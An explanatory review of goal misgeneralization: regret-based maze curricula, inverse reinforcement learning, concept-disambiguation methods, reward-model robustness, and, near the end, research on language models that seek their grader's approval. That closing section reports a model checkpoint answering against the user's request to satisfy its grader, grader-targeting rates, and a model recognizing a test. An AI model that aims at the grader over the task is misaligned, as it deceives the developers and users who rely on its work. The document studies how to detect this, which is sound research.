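It matters that the adversary looks for high regret and not just low return, because the randomly placed walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in such a maze, the lowest possible return, so an adversary that minimizes return may select it even though its regret is also 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried return-minimizing adversaries in the corner maze, about 80% of the levels the adversaries kept were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with 18% from the ordinary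 generator. The agents did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a coin is hidden to the left or right, and the agent has time to search only one side. It can only guess, which gives a regret of 0.5. An adversary can always choose such levels, so the worst-case regret never falls below 0.5, and the agent has no incentive to fix another failure with a regret of only 0.4, such as running past a coin in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of minimax regret, which then reduces regret in the remaining levels, could solve this problem. Their own mazes avoid it because the agent sees the entire grid.

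### A corner, a dish and a set of keys

All three environments use a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives the grid as layers of zeros and ones, with separate layers for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. This input has no backgrounds or colours, so the agents' failures cannot come from reacting to them.

In *Cheese in the Corner*, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and in a random place in distinguishing levels. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which can be anywhere, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and dish are in different places, and the run ends when the mouse reaches either. To bias the agent toward the proxy, the researchers gave it six identical layers showing the dish and one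 showing the cheese.

*Keys and Chests* is based on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

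Here the proxy is a useful means to the goal, whereas the corner and the dish only coincide with it. The agent could tell keys from chests and was right to collect keys, but it had not learned when to stop, because it had never had more keys than it could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may also have been easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The ordinary levels are only approximately non-distinguishing, since an agent that values keys for their own sake may take a slightly longer route.

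### Three ways of choosing the next maze

*Domain randomization* is the standard method. It generates 256 levels, a fixed share α of them from the distinguishing generator. The agent plays 128 steps in each level, PPO updates its policy, and the cycle repeats with new levels.

The second method grew out of a technique that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay*. It gives every level the agent has played a score for how much the agent could still learn from it, then returns to high-scoring levels more often. The chance of choosing a level is proportional to

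(1 / rank)^(1/T),

where the level with the highest score has rank 1, and a lower temperature T favours the top of the list more strongly. With the temperature of 0.1 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the second level on the list has only 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. The method makes a tenth of its choices differently, favouring levels the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date.

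The original version scored a level by how badly the critic had predicted the returns there. It improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with UCB-DrAC, the image augmentation method, it raised them by more than 76% over standard training, so choosing levels and altering images can evidently complement each other. For undecided goals, however, prediction error is a doubtful score. A level in which the agent always fails soon gets a low score, because constant failure is easy to predict. This is useful if the level is too hard for now, but levels in which a mouse fails because it always runs to the corner also get low scores.

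*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced this score with an estimate of regret. In its *robust* version, the agent plays freshly generated levels only so that the method can estimate the agent's regret, and it learns only from levels the method has kept. This is because training on random levels pulls the agent towards doing well on average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth of the training comes from random levels, the final policy's worst-case regret may be up to 0.2 higher than necessary, even once neither the agent nor the adversary can improve further. Without training on random levels, this gap disappears.

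In the mazes, robust prioritized level replay works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of new levels from the same mix as domain randomization, let the agent play them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. In about one cycle out of three, choose levels from the store instead, train the agent on them and update their estimates.

The third method, ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels"), adds a step after each round of training. It copies the levels the agent has just played, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, and stores the copies with high regret. An edit may add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit moves the cheese out of the corner or changes the number of keys. ACCEL can therefore turn one distinguishing level into many, but it has to find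 the first one in the training mix.

### What was the best possible score?

Both methods require the regret in each level, which depends on the best return that any policy could earn there. A program can calculate this return in small mazes. With the discount factor of 0.999 in these experiments, cheese at the end of a 20-step path is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. In mazes with keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these exact values to simulate a better estimator than designers have in practice.

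The realistic estimator calculates regret as the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average return there. It therefore can't detect that a mouse is missing the cheese unless the mouse has reached it at least once. If a mouse that always runs to the corner has never touched the cheese in some maze, its best and current returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 0.98. If the mouse once reached the cheese by chance after 100 steps, the estimate rises to about 0.91, which is close enough to keep the maze in the store.

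Such luck is much rarer in Keys and Chests. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but when there are ten chests, it will sometimes open three by chance. Suppose it has done so once in such a level and now opens two. Its estimated regret is then about 1. In a level with only three chests, it may never have opened more than one, so the estimate is 0 even though it could open two more. An adversary that relies on these estimates prefers the ordinary level with ten chests, when it should prefer the one with three.

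### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Environment | Share needed by domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | All manage with 1%, some with less |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Most do better than domain randomization below that |
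| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL manages with every share tested if it knows the exact regret, but does worse than domain randomization if it has to estimate it |

With smaller shares, the agents trained by domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they carried many more keys. This is good evidence that they pursued the proxy rather than just getting lost.

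The figure for the corner maze is surprisingly high. Training lasted 200 million steps, or about 1.5 million levels at 256 levels per cycle. With α at 1%, about 15,000 levels came from the distinguishing generator, and the mouse trained with domain randomization still misgeneralized. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded even with α at 1 in 100,000, when by the same arithmetic it would have drawn only about 16 such levels from the training mix. These were enough because ACCEL kept them, copied them with different walls and trained on them repeatedly, whereas domain randomization used each level once.

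Longer training helped domain randomization, but not much. In the dish maze with α at 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million. However, regret-based methods need extra play to estimate regret, so a run in one of the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

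When the researchers removed five of the six layers that showed the dish, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small values of α. Adding layers made domain randomization much more likely to produce an agent that preferred the dish, but the adversary still picked out distinguishing levels about as strongly. How conspicuous a proxy is can therefore determine which goal an agent learns, as it did with colours and shapes, but it need not stop an adversary from detecting that the agent has learned the wrong one.

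None of the methods was perfect. As α fell, the adversaries found fewer distinguishing levels, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed when α was low enough. When single agents were tested with the cheese in each of 122 squares of the same maze, some had blind spots, squares where they did not reliably get the cheese. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only in a square region around the corner, as in the earlier cheese mazes, while the test levels had it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly with every size of region, but the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese in some cases.

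Newer work has focused on improving the regret estimate, which is the weak point. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels and that their own measure, Maximised Negative Advantage, identifies them better. They aim to improve generalization overall, and it is an open question whether their measure would also identify the levels with too many keys.

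*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by *learnability* rather than estimated regret. Learnability is high if the agent sometimes succeeds in a level but has not mastered it. It could be a poor criterion for undecided goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner never succeeds in most distinguishing levels, so those levels would score no higher than a maze with the cheese walled in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They expect it might help to the extent that it leads to more training in distinguishing levels.

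### When training contains no distinguishing level

At α = 0, the generator puts the cheese in the corner in every level. With no levels that distinguish the two goals, replay has nothing to amplify, and neither does ACCEL with its ordinary edits. Both methods fail, as does domain randomization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an edit that moves the cheese to a random place. This let ACCEL fill its store with distinguishing levels, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. A weaker version moved the cheese out of the corner only with probability α and otherwise put it back there. This did worse than leaving the cheese in place, because most edits of a distinguishing level turned it into an ordinary one.

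The agent can play an edited maze, and the reward rule determines again whether it has succeeded, whereas the altered pictures in the corridor kept their old labels. The designer only has to consider that the cheese might be somewhere else, not work out what the mouse should then do.

Somebody still has to think of that edit, as somebody did with moving the coin in CoinRun. The theorem has the same limitation, because its adversary can search only the levels the designer has made available. If none of those levels distinguishes the two goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

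### If the reward is wrong in rare levels

Regret depends on the reward rule. If the rule rewarded reaching the corner, a mouse that ran there would have zero regret in every maze, and the adversary would find no behavior to correct.

A rarer mistake could be worse. Suppose the rule works everywhere except in one level out of 100,000, where a bug gives a large reward for bumping into a certain wall. Under domain randomization, the agent would rarely encounter this level and probably wouldn't learn to exploit it. A regret-based adversary with an exact estimator would detect that the agent was missing a large reward, and ACCEL would make copies of the level until the agent had learned to bump into the wall. The method amplifies rare training signals whether they correct the agent's behavior or come from a bug.

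Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a step in this direction by training a policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. In the corner maze, such a set might include both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". An agent that had to do reasonably well under both could go to the corner first and then to the cheese. This would hedge between the two goals without deciding which was intended. It would also be impossible in the dish maze, where reaching either object ends the run.

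Regret also treats all shortfalls of the same size alike. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that results stated relative to the best possible performance cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In the cheese mazes this baseline is 0, because no cheese gets eaten without a mouse. A mouse that sits in the corner also earns 0, so its regret is nearly as high as it can be, but it has done no damage. A robot that pursued the wrong goal in a furnished house could do much worse than one left switched off. A bound on regret would rule this out only if the bound were smaller than the gap between the best possible result and the result of leaving the robot off.

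## Choosing environments and questions that reveal the goal

Choosing levels by regret works only if the reward rule is right in the levels that matter. A designer who cannot write such a rule may still recognize the intended behaviour or be able to demonstrate it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations from an expert, someone who already pursues the goal, to infer a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. There are always many such reward functions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how far an observer can reduce this ambiguity by choosing the environments in which to watch the expert.

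### Differences that never matter and differences not yet seen

Amin and Singh give each of d states its own reward and distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to work the rewards out. *Representational unidentifiability* concerns differences that would not affect behaviour in any environment. Four states might have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3, so an optimal agent behaves the same way under both. The observer therefore loses nothing by setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. (A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh set this case aside.)

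*Experimental unidentifiability* concerns differences that do affect behaviour, but only in environments the observer has not yet tried. For example, an expert in a small grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Square y might be worthless, or the expert might value it, but less than x, and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. Suppose the expert goes to y and stays there when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, y must then be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as much as x. The coin and the wall in CoinRun are another such case.

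### Halving the possibilities

Amin and Singh's algorithm can remove experimental unidentifiability almost completely if the observer can build any environment. It first looks for the best state by arranging the states in pairs. In each state, the expert can either stay or move to the other state of the pair, and this choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each new environment halves the number of candidates, and about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best of d states. The same procedure finds the worst state.

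In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying, which earns that state's reward R(s) for certain, and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. If the expert stays when α is 0.5, R(s) is at least 0.5, and the next environment can offer a gamble worth 0.75. Each environment halves the range of possible rewards for all the states at once.

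The algorithm needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to find every reward to within ε, where d is the number of states. With 1,024 states and an ε of 0.01, that means 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 27 in all. If only the coin and the wall could matter, a single environment would be enough to tell which of them the expert prefers.

Real observers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also ran a simulation in which the observer could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their program kept track of all the reward functions that fitted the expert's behaviour so far. It then generated ten random mazes and picked the one that would rule out the most reward functions if the expert's behaviour were as uninformative as possible.

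The error is measured in the square where the program's estimate was furthest off. With a single maze, it was more than 5 even in the best set-up tried. With chosen mazes, it fell to about 0.97 after 16 mazes and 0.27 after 25. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random still had an error of 0.97 after 25. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because they kept producing mazes much like those the observer had already used.

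### When nobody can choose the environments

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks. The reward in each task is the sum of a stated part, which changes from task to task, and an unstated part, which stays the same. For a self-driving car, the stated part might reward parking in a gap and the unstated part might penalize boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the unstated part to within ε from O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

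If the agent cannot choose the tasks, it acts on a reward function at the centre of the set of candidates that remain. Whenever its behaviour falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates what it should have done, which cuts the set through its centre. The agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. If the only unknowns are the two weights for the coin and the wall, each between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.1, the formula in the proof gives at most 48 mistakes.

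This limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again, but it learns nothing more about the reward. Amin and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that it ever identifies the reward. An agent could act perfectly in 100,000 levels with the coin at the wall and make its first mistake in the next level, so someone would still have to be watching to correct it.

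Sometimes several experts with the same goal already work in different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how different these environments have to be. Their experts choose better actions more often but keep some randomness, so the frequencies of their actions show how strongly they prefer one to another. Even so, a single expert's behaviour fits some reward function for any assignment of values to the states. With two experts in an environment of |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values, and each combination of a state and an action gives one equation, since the reward must be the same for both experts. The observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, exactly if

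rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1,

with the rows for all actions a stacked on top of each other. T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from state to state under action a in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors, and I is the identity matrix. The rank counts the independent equations. One unknown always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no behaviour.

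Two environments that differ only in colour have the same transition probabilities. If their discount factors are also the same, the two halves of the matrix are identical and its rank is at most |S|, so the second expert adds no information about the goal. In a grid of 100 squares, making random slips more common in one environment than in the other was enough to reveal the goal.

No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the wind, changes independently of everything the agent does. But Rolland and colleagues also show that identifying the reward may be unnecessary. If watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the existing experts leads to optimal behaviour there. This condition applies the idea of goal identifiability to demonstrations. In a windy grid, four experts who faced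 different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind, although the reward remained ambiguous.

### Why an ordinary agent cannot do this

The observers in these papers keep an explicit set of candidate rewards, have a model of how each environment works, and assume that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. In contrast, PPO training on CoinRun adjusts a single policy until it earns the reward, and the policy contains no list of other goals that would have earned it just as well. The agent therefore cannot work out which new level would be informative.

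Understanding the environment well doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. An agent could predict exactly what will happen if it touches the coin and still run to the wall. Friedl and colleagues cite a result that an agent that remains capable when its environment changes must have learned the environment's true causal workings, but they point out that this result takes the agent's goal as given.

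### Fifty levels and one answer

Armstrong and colleagues gave a CoinRun agent two explicit hypotheses about the reward. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and collected examples of situations that did and did not bring a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images, which show how the character is moving, and a grey bar that encodes its action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 steps.

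An algorithm called ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", compared the new images with the old examples and produced two reward functions. Both fitted the training levels, but one gave high scores for being at the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two functions. For a second agent, a person looked at two pictures, each with a high score under one of the functions, and provided a single bit of information by picking the one that showed success. This agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

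| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that keeps moving right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels, so the differences are very unlikely to come from chance in the choice of levels. The behaviour in individual levels is also consistent with a change of goal. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping at the end wall, while the agent with the human answer turned back for the coin.

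Armstrong and colleagues' agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practiced in levels with moved coins, so part of its gain could come from greater skill. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same practice but reward it for reaching the right-hand end. The paper reports only one figure for each kind of agent, so readers cannot tell how much the results would change with a new random seed, and it tests only one game. The algorithm was proprietary, so other researchers could not check or repeat the central step from the paper. Several of the paper's authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI, which developed the algorithm.

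The prudent agent's result is interesting because nobody told it anything about the goal. But hedging can mean a detour, as in the corner maze. If touching the coin ends the run, an agent can collect both rewards only by going to the wall first and then coming back.

### Training predictors to disagree

ACE belongs to a family of methods that train several predictors to agree on the old data and disagree on the new. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes one called DivDis, for classifying images and text. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and that the designer also has unlabelled photographs that mix animals and landscapes. DivDis trains one network with two outputs, or heads. Both heads have to classify the training photographs correctly, while a penalty discourages them from giving related answers on the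 unlabelled ones.

It would not help to reward the heads simply for giving opposite answers. A head that recognizes animals and a head that gives the opposite answer every time disagree completely, yet both look only at the animal. DivDis therefore penalizes the *mutual information* between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

KL[p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂)]

Here p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) is how often each combination of answers occurs, and p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂) is how often it would occur if the answers were independent. If half the unlabelled photographs show cows, two heads that recognize animals have a mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69, whether their answers are always identical or always opposite. If each animal appears equally often in each landscape, a head that recognizes animals and one that recognizes landscapes have a mutual information of 0.

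In the second stage, DivDis selects a head by finding the photographs on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and having a person label a few of them. In one experiment a single label was enough. In another, all the waterbirds in the training set were in front of water and all the landbirds in front of land. On the combination of bird and background with the worst results, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. Lee, Yao and Finn also describe a way to choose a head without new labels, by having a person look at a map of the pixels that each head relies on. But that person also has to know whether the goal is to identify the bird or the background. They acknowledge that the second stage needs information that the first did not have.

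The first stage can also fail. Suppose animal and landscape conflict in only 10% of the unlabelled photographs, and cows and camels are equally common. Two independent heads would disagree on 50% of the photographs, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the two concepts they should learn. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of ACE that addresses this problem. The designer sets a minimum for the share of unlabelled examples on which the concepts conflict. ACE then selects that share of the examples, starting with those on which the heads already disagree most, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples alone.

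ACE did better than DivDis and the other methods when the minimum and the true share were both 10%. A minimum of 50% worked best when the true share was 50% or more, but worked badly when the true share was lower. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the share from the unlabelled data, though they knew the right answers when they chose its cut-off. They also concede that the heads may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either concept. Their experiments cover images and text but not reinforcement learning, and Aligned AI funded part of the work, so the paper makes the method more open but does not confirm the CoinRun result.

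*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data) finds that training more heads does not solve such problems in practice. Success depends on how well the learning algorithm matches the unlabelled data, and using the second-best algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

### Asking for help at the wrong moment

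An agent could also ask an expert whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, without using hypotheses. Trinh and colleagues tried this with a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin at the end of the level. The expert was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places and could take over for a single move.

At first the agent asked when it was unsure what to do. The researchers recorded how confident it was about its moves in ordinary levels, then had it ask in the new levels whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of those values. They tried five measures of confidence, and with each one the agent collected more coins than when it never asked, even if it asked rarely.

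But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. This makes sense if its goal is to move right, because a coin in the middle of the level gives such an agent no reason to doubt its next move. These measures detect doubt about how to act, but not doubt about what the designer wants. Comparing two reward hypotheses like those in the ACE experiment could detect the second kind of doubt, because their scores differ as soon as the agent reaches a misplaced coin.

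Trinh and colleagues then used a detector that learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. It did barely better than the confidence measures when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal summary of the image, but the requests for help it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin. Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random. Random requests probably work well because many come early in the level, while the expert can still steer towards the coin.

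*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) found the same weakness in a larger study, which compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. In 10 of the 19, results improved substantially if a network learned when to ask by practising with the expert in the test environment, which a designer normally could not arrange. The study made the CoinRun levels harder instead of moving the coin, so its results are mostly about agents that lack a skill. An agent with the wrong goal should be harder to help, because it may pursue that goal without difficulty.

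Some theoretical work examines when an agent can safely ask for help less and less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent never observes its rewards and learns about them only through a mentor's choices. The aim is for the agent to ask for help on a share of steps that falls towards zero. This requires that the mentor's action in one situation be almost as good in any similar situation, so the result depends on how one measures similarity. Two CoinRun images that differ only in the position of the coin are nearly identical pixel by pixel, but the mentor might go right in one and left in the other. The measure therefore has to give weight to the coin, and choosing such a measure already requires some idea of the goal.

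### What the unlabelled levels leave open

The learner in the corridor began with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the proxy. Suppose it is given 50 levels with the coin in new places, but no demonstrations or rewards. If these levels are equally likely whichever goal the designer has in mind, the odds stay at 9 to 1. (A designer who moves the coin on purpose may be giving a hint, but the learner can use it only if it has information about the designer's reasons.) One answer from a person who is right 95% of the time would shift the odds as much as a demonstration in a distinguishing level did.

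The 50 levels do provide a good question to ask the designer, because they contain situations that distinguish the two goals. ACE and DivDis are ways of finding those situations. But, as with the flag in the corridor, two designers with different goals could look at the same two pictures and pick different ones, and no analysis of the levels could predict which picture a designer would pick.

The person can also choose only among the hypotheses the method produces. If those are only "coin" and "wall", the person can't reject a mixture such as "run right until a coin comes into view". Telling eight hypotheses apart would take at least three yes-or-no answers, instead of the one needed for two. The pictures must also show how the hypotheses differ, which is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder if no one can check the answer to the question.

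## Language models: answer style, the task and the grader's approval

A person can choose between two pictures from a game, but a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore automate most of the judging. For programming tasks, the *grader* may be a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if the code passes. For open-ended questions, developers collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives an answer A to a question Q a score s(Q, A). The gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

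P(A₁ over A₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(Q, A₁) − s(Q, A₂)])

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 points has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, so mistakes in the scores carry over to its behaviour.

### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

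Suppose the winning answer in most recorded pairs is both more accurate and longer. If the reward model weights accuracy by w₁ and length by w₂, the winner scores w₁ + w₂ higher. The choices determine only this sum, as with the coin and the wall. A reward model that puts most of the weight on length will train the language model to ramble.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to separate the two weights with altered pairs of answers. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

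1. A large language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. For one quality at a time, a language model rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and sets them against an unrelated question. These pairs get the label "tie".
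4. An ordinary reward model checks the new pairs, and the method keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure. The final reward model trains on these and the original human choices.

In an invented example of the second step, the question is "Why does the Moon have phases?" The first answer is that we see more or less of the Moon's sunlit half as it orbits the Earth. The rewritten answer is that the Earth's shadow covers more or less of the Moon as it orbits. The two are about equally long and equally confident, but the second is wrong. A reward model that scores only length and tone gives them the same score, so it assigns a 50% probability to the first answer being preferred. Training on the label pushes this probability towards 100%. Training on this pair increases *sensitivity* to accuracy, because only w₁ can make the correct answer score higher.

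The third step pairs the question "How do I poach an egg?" with a long and a short explanation of the Moon's phases. Neither answers the question, so the label is a tie. If the reward model still scores the longer explanation 2 points higher, it gives that explanation an 88% probability of being preferred, and training on the tie label pulls this towards 50%. The pair teaches *invariance* to length because it pushes w₂ towards 0.

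A simpler tie would be the same explanation written once as a paragraph and once as a list. Srivastava and colleagues also describe ties that keep the content constant in this way. But the designer then has to think of each style that might mislead the reward model. With an unrelated question, all the differences between the two answers become irrelevant at once. This also helps with a side effect of the second step, which is that making an answer clearer often makes it longer, so the rewritten pair may again determine only w₁ + w₂. Pairing the same two answers with the egg question then isolates w₂.

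On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%. Gains reached 13.18% on safety questions and 7.19% on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also had reward models pick the best of N answers from a language model. This gets harder as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with a rare quirk that the reward model overrates. Crome kept its advantage as N increased.

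Crome requires a list of the qualities that matter in an answer, which is usually shorter than the list of irrelevant features that image augmentation requires. Choosing those qualities still involves a judgement about the goal, which a language model makes here. A publisher of pocket guides might count brevity as a quality, and for that publisher the egg pair would teach the wrong preference. The ties also treat any quality that doesn't depend on the question, such as politeness, as irrelevant. But an answer that insults the reader is worse than a polite one, even if both are about the Moon and the question was about eggs. The gain on safety questions suggests that this did little harm in practice, perhaps because the original human choices and the rewritten pairs still reward such qualities.

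### A proxy that comes with every reward

Length and accuracy can vary separately, so we can build a pair in which the longer answer is not the more accurate one. It is much harder to separate another proxy, the grader's approval, from what the developers want. A language model may detect that a grader will score its work and predict fairly well what the grader checks. It could then learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader will score highly. Both strategies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

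Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this with the agent that ran past the coin. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that earns high rewards without representing its grader is not reward-seeking in this sense.

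Distinguishing levels could correct the mouse in the cheese mazes because the reward rule was right in them. A language model's reward is the grader's verdict. If the verdict is right, a model that predicts it correctly can earn as much reward by aiming for approval as by aiming to do the task. If the verdict is wrong, the two strategies lead to different answers, but training then rewards aiming for approval.

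Some models write about their graders while reasoning. Højmark and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answers with an even number. The model was a late *checkpoint* (a saved version) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints from this line of models reasoned about graders in 30–32% of cases, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. Written reasoning therefore doesn't reveal every case, and Højmark and colleagues looked for a test based on behaviour.

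### Changing what the model believes about its grader

The obvious test is to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things. Capable models may not believe this or may suspect a test. For instance, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style the user preferred, so it is unclear what it would have done if it hadn't recognized the test.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents describe what the grader or someone else prefers but never how AI models respond, because the model might imitate the responses described.

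Most of the preferences concern choices of Python style in which neither option is better. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop, enclose text in single or double quotes, and write code that either handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The preferences come from four *authorities*: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws.

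In early experiments, the documents gave the preference of only one authority, and the test failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and began writing comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could similarly infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore put two authorities in conflict and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers comprehensions and the developer D prefers loops, and in the other's they prefer the opposite. Let R be the share of programs with comprehensions. The measure of reward-seeking is

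Δ = logit R(G: comprehensions, D: loops) − logit R(G: loops, D: comprehensions),

where logit R = log[R / (1 − R)]. A model that ignores both authorities has a Δ of 0, even if it is very fond of comprehensions, because the fondness raises both terms equally. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the developer.

Like moving the coin, this is a distinguishing test, but it changes only what the model believes the grader approves of. It needs no reward, so it avoids the problem that the grader's verdict and the reward always coincide in training.

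To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

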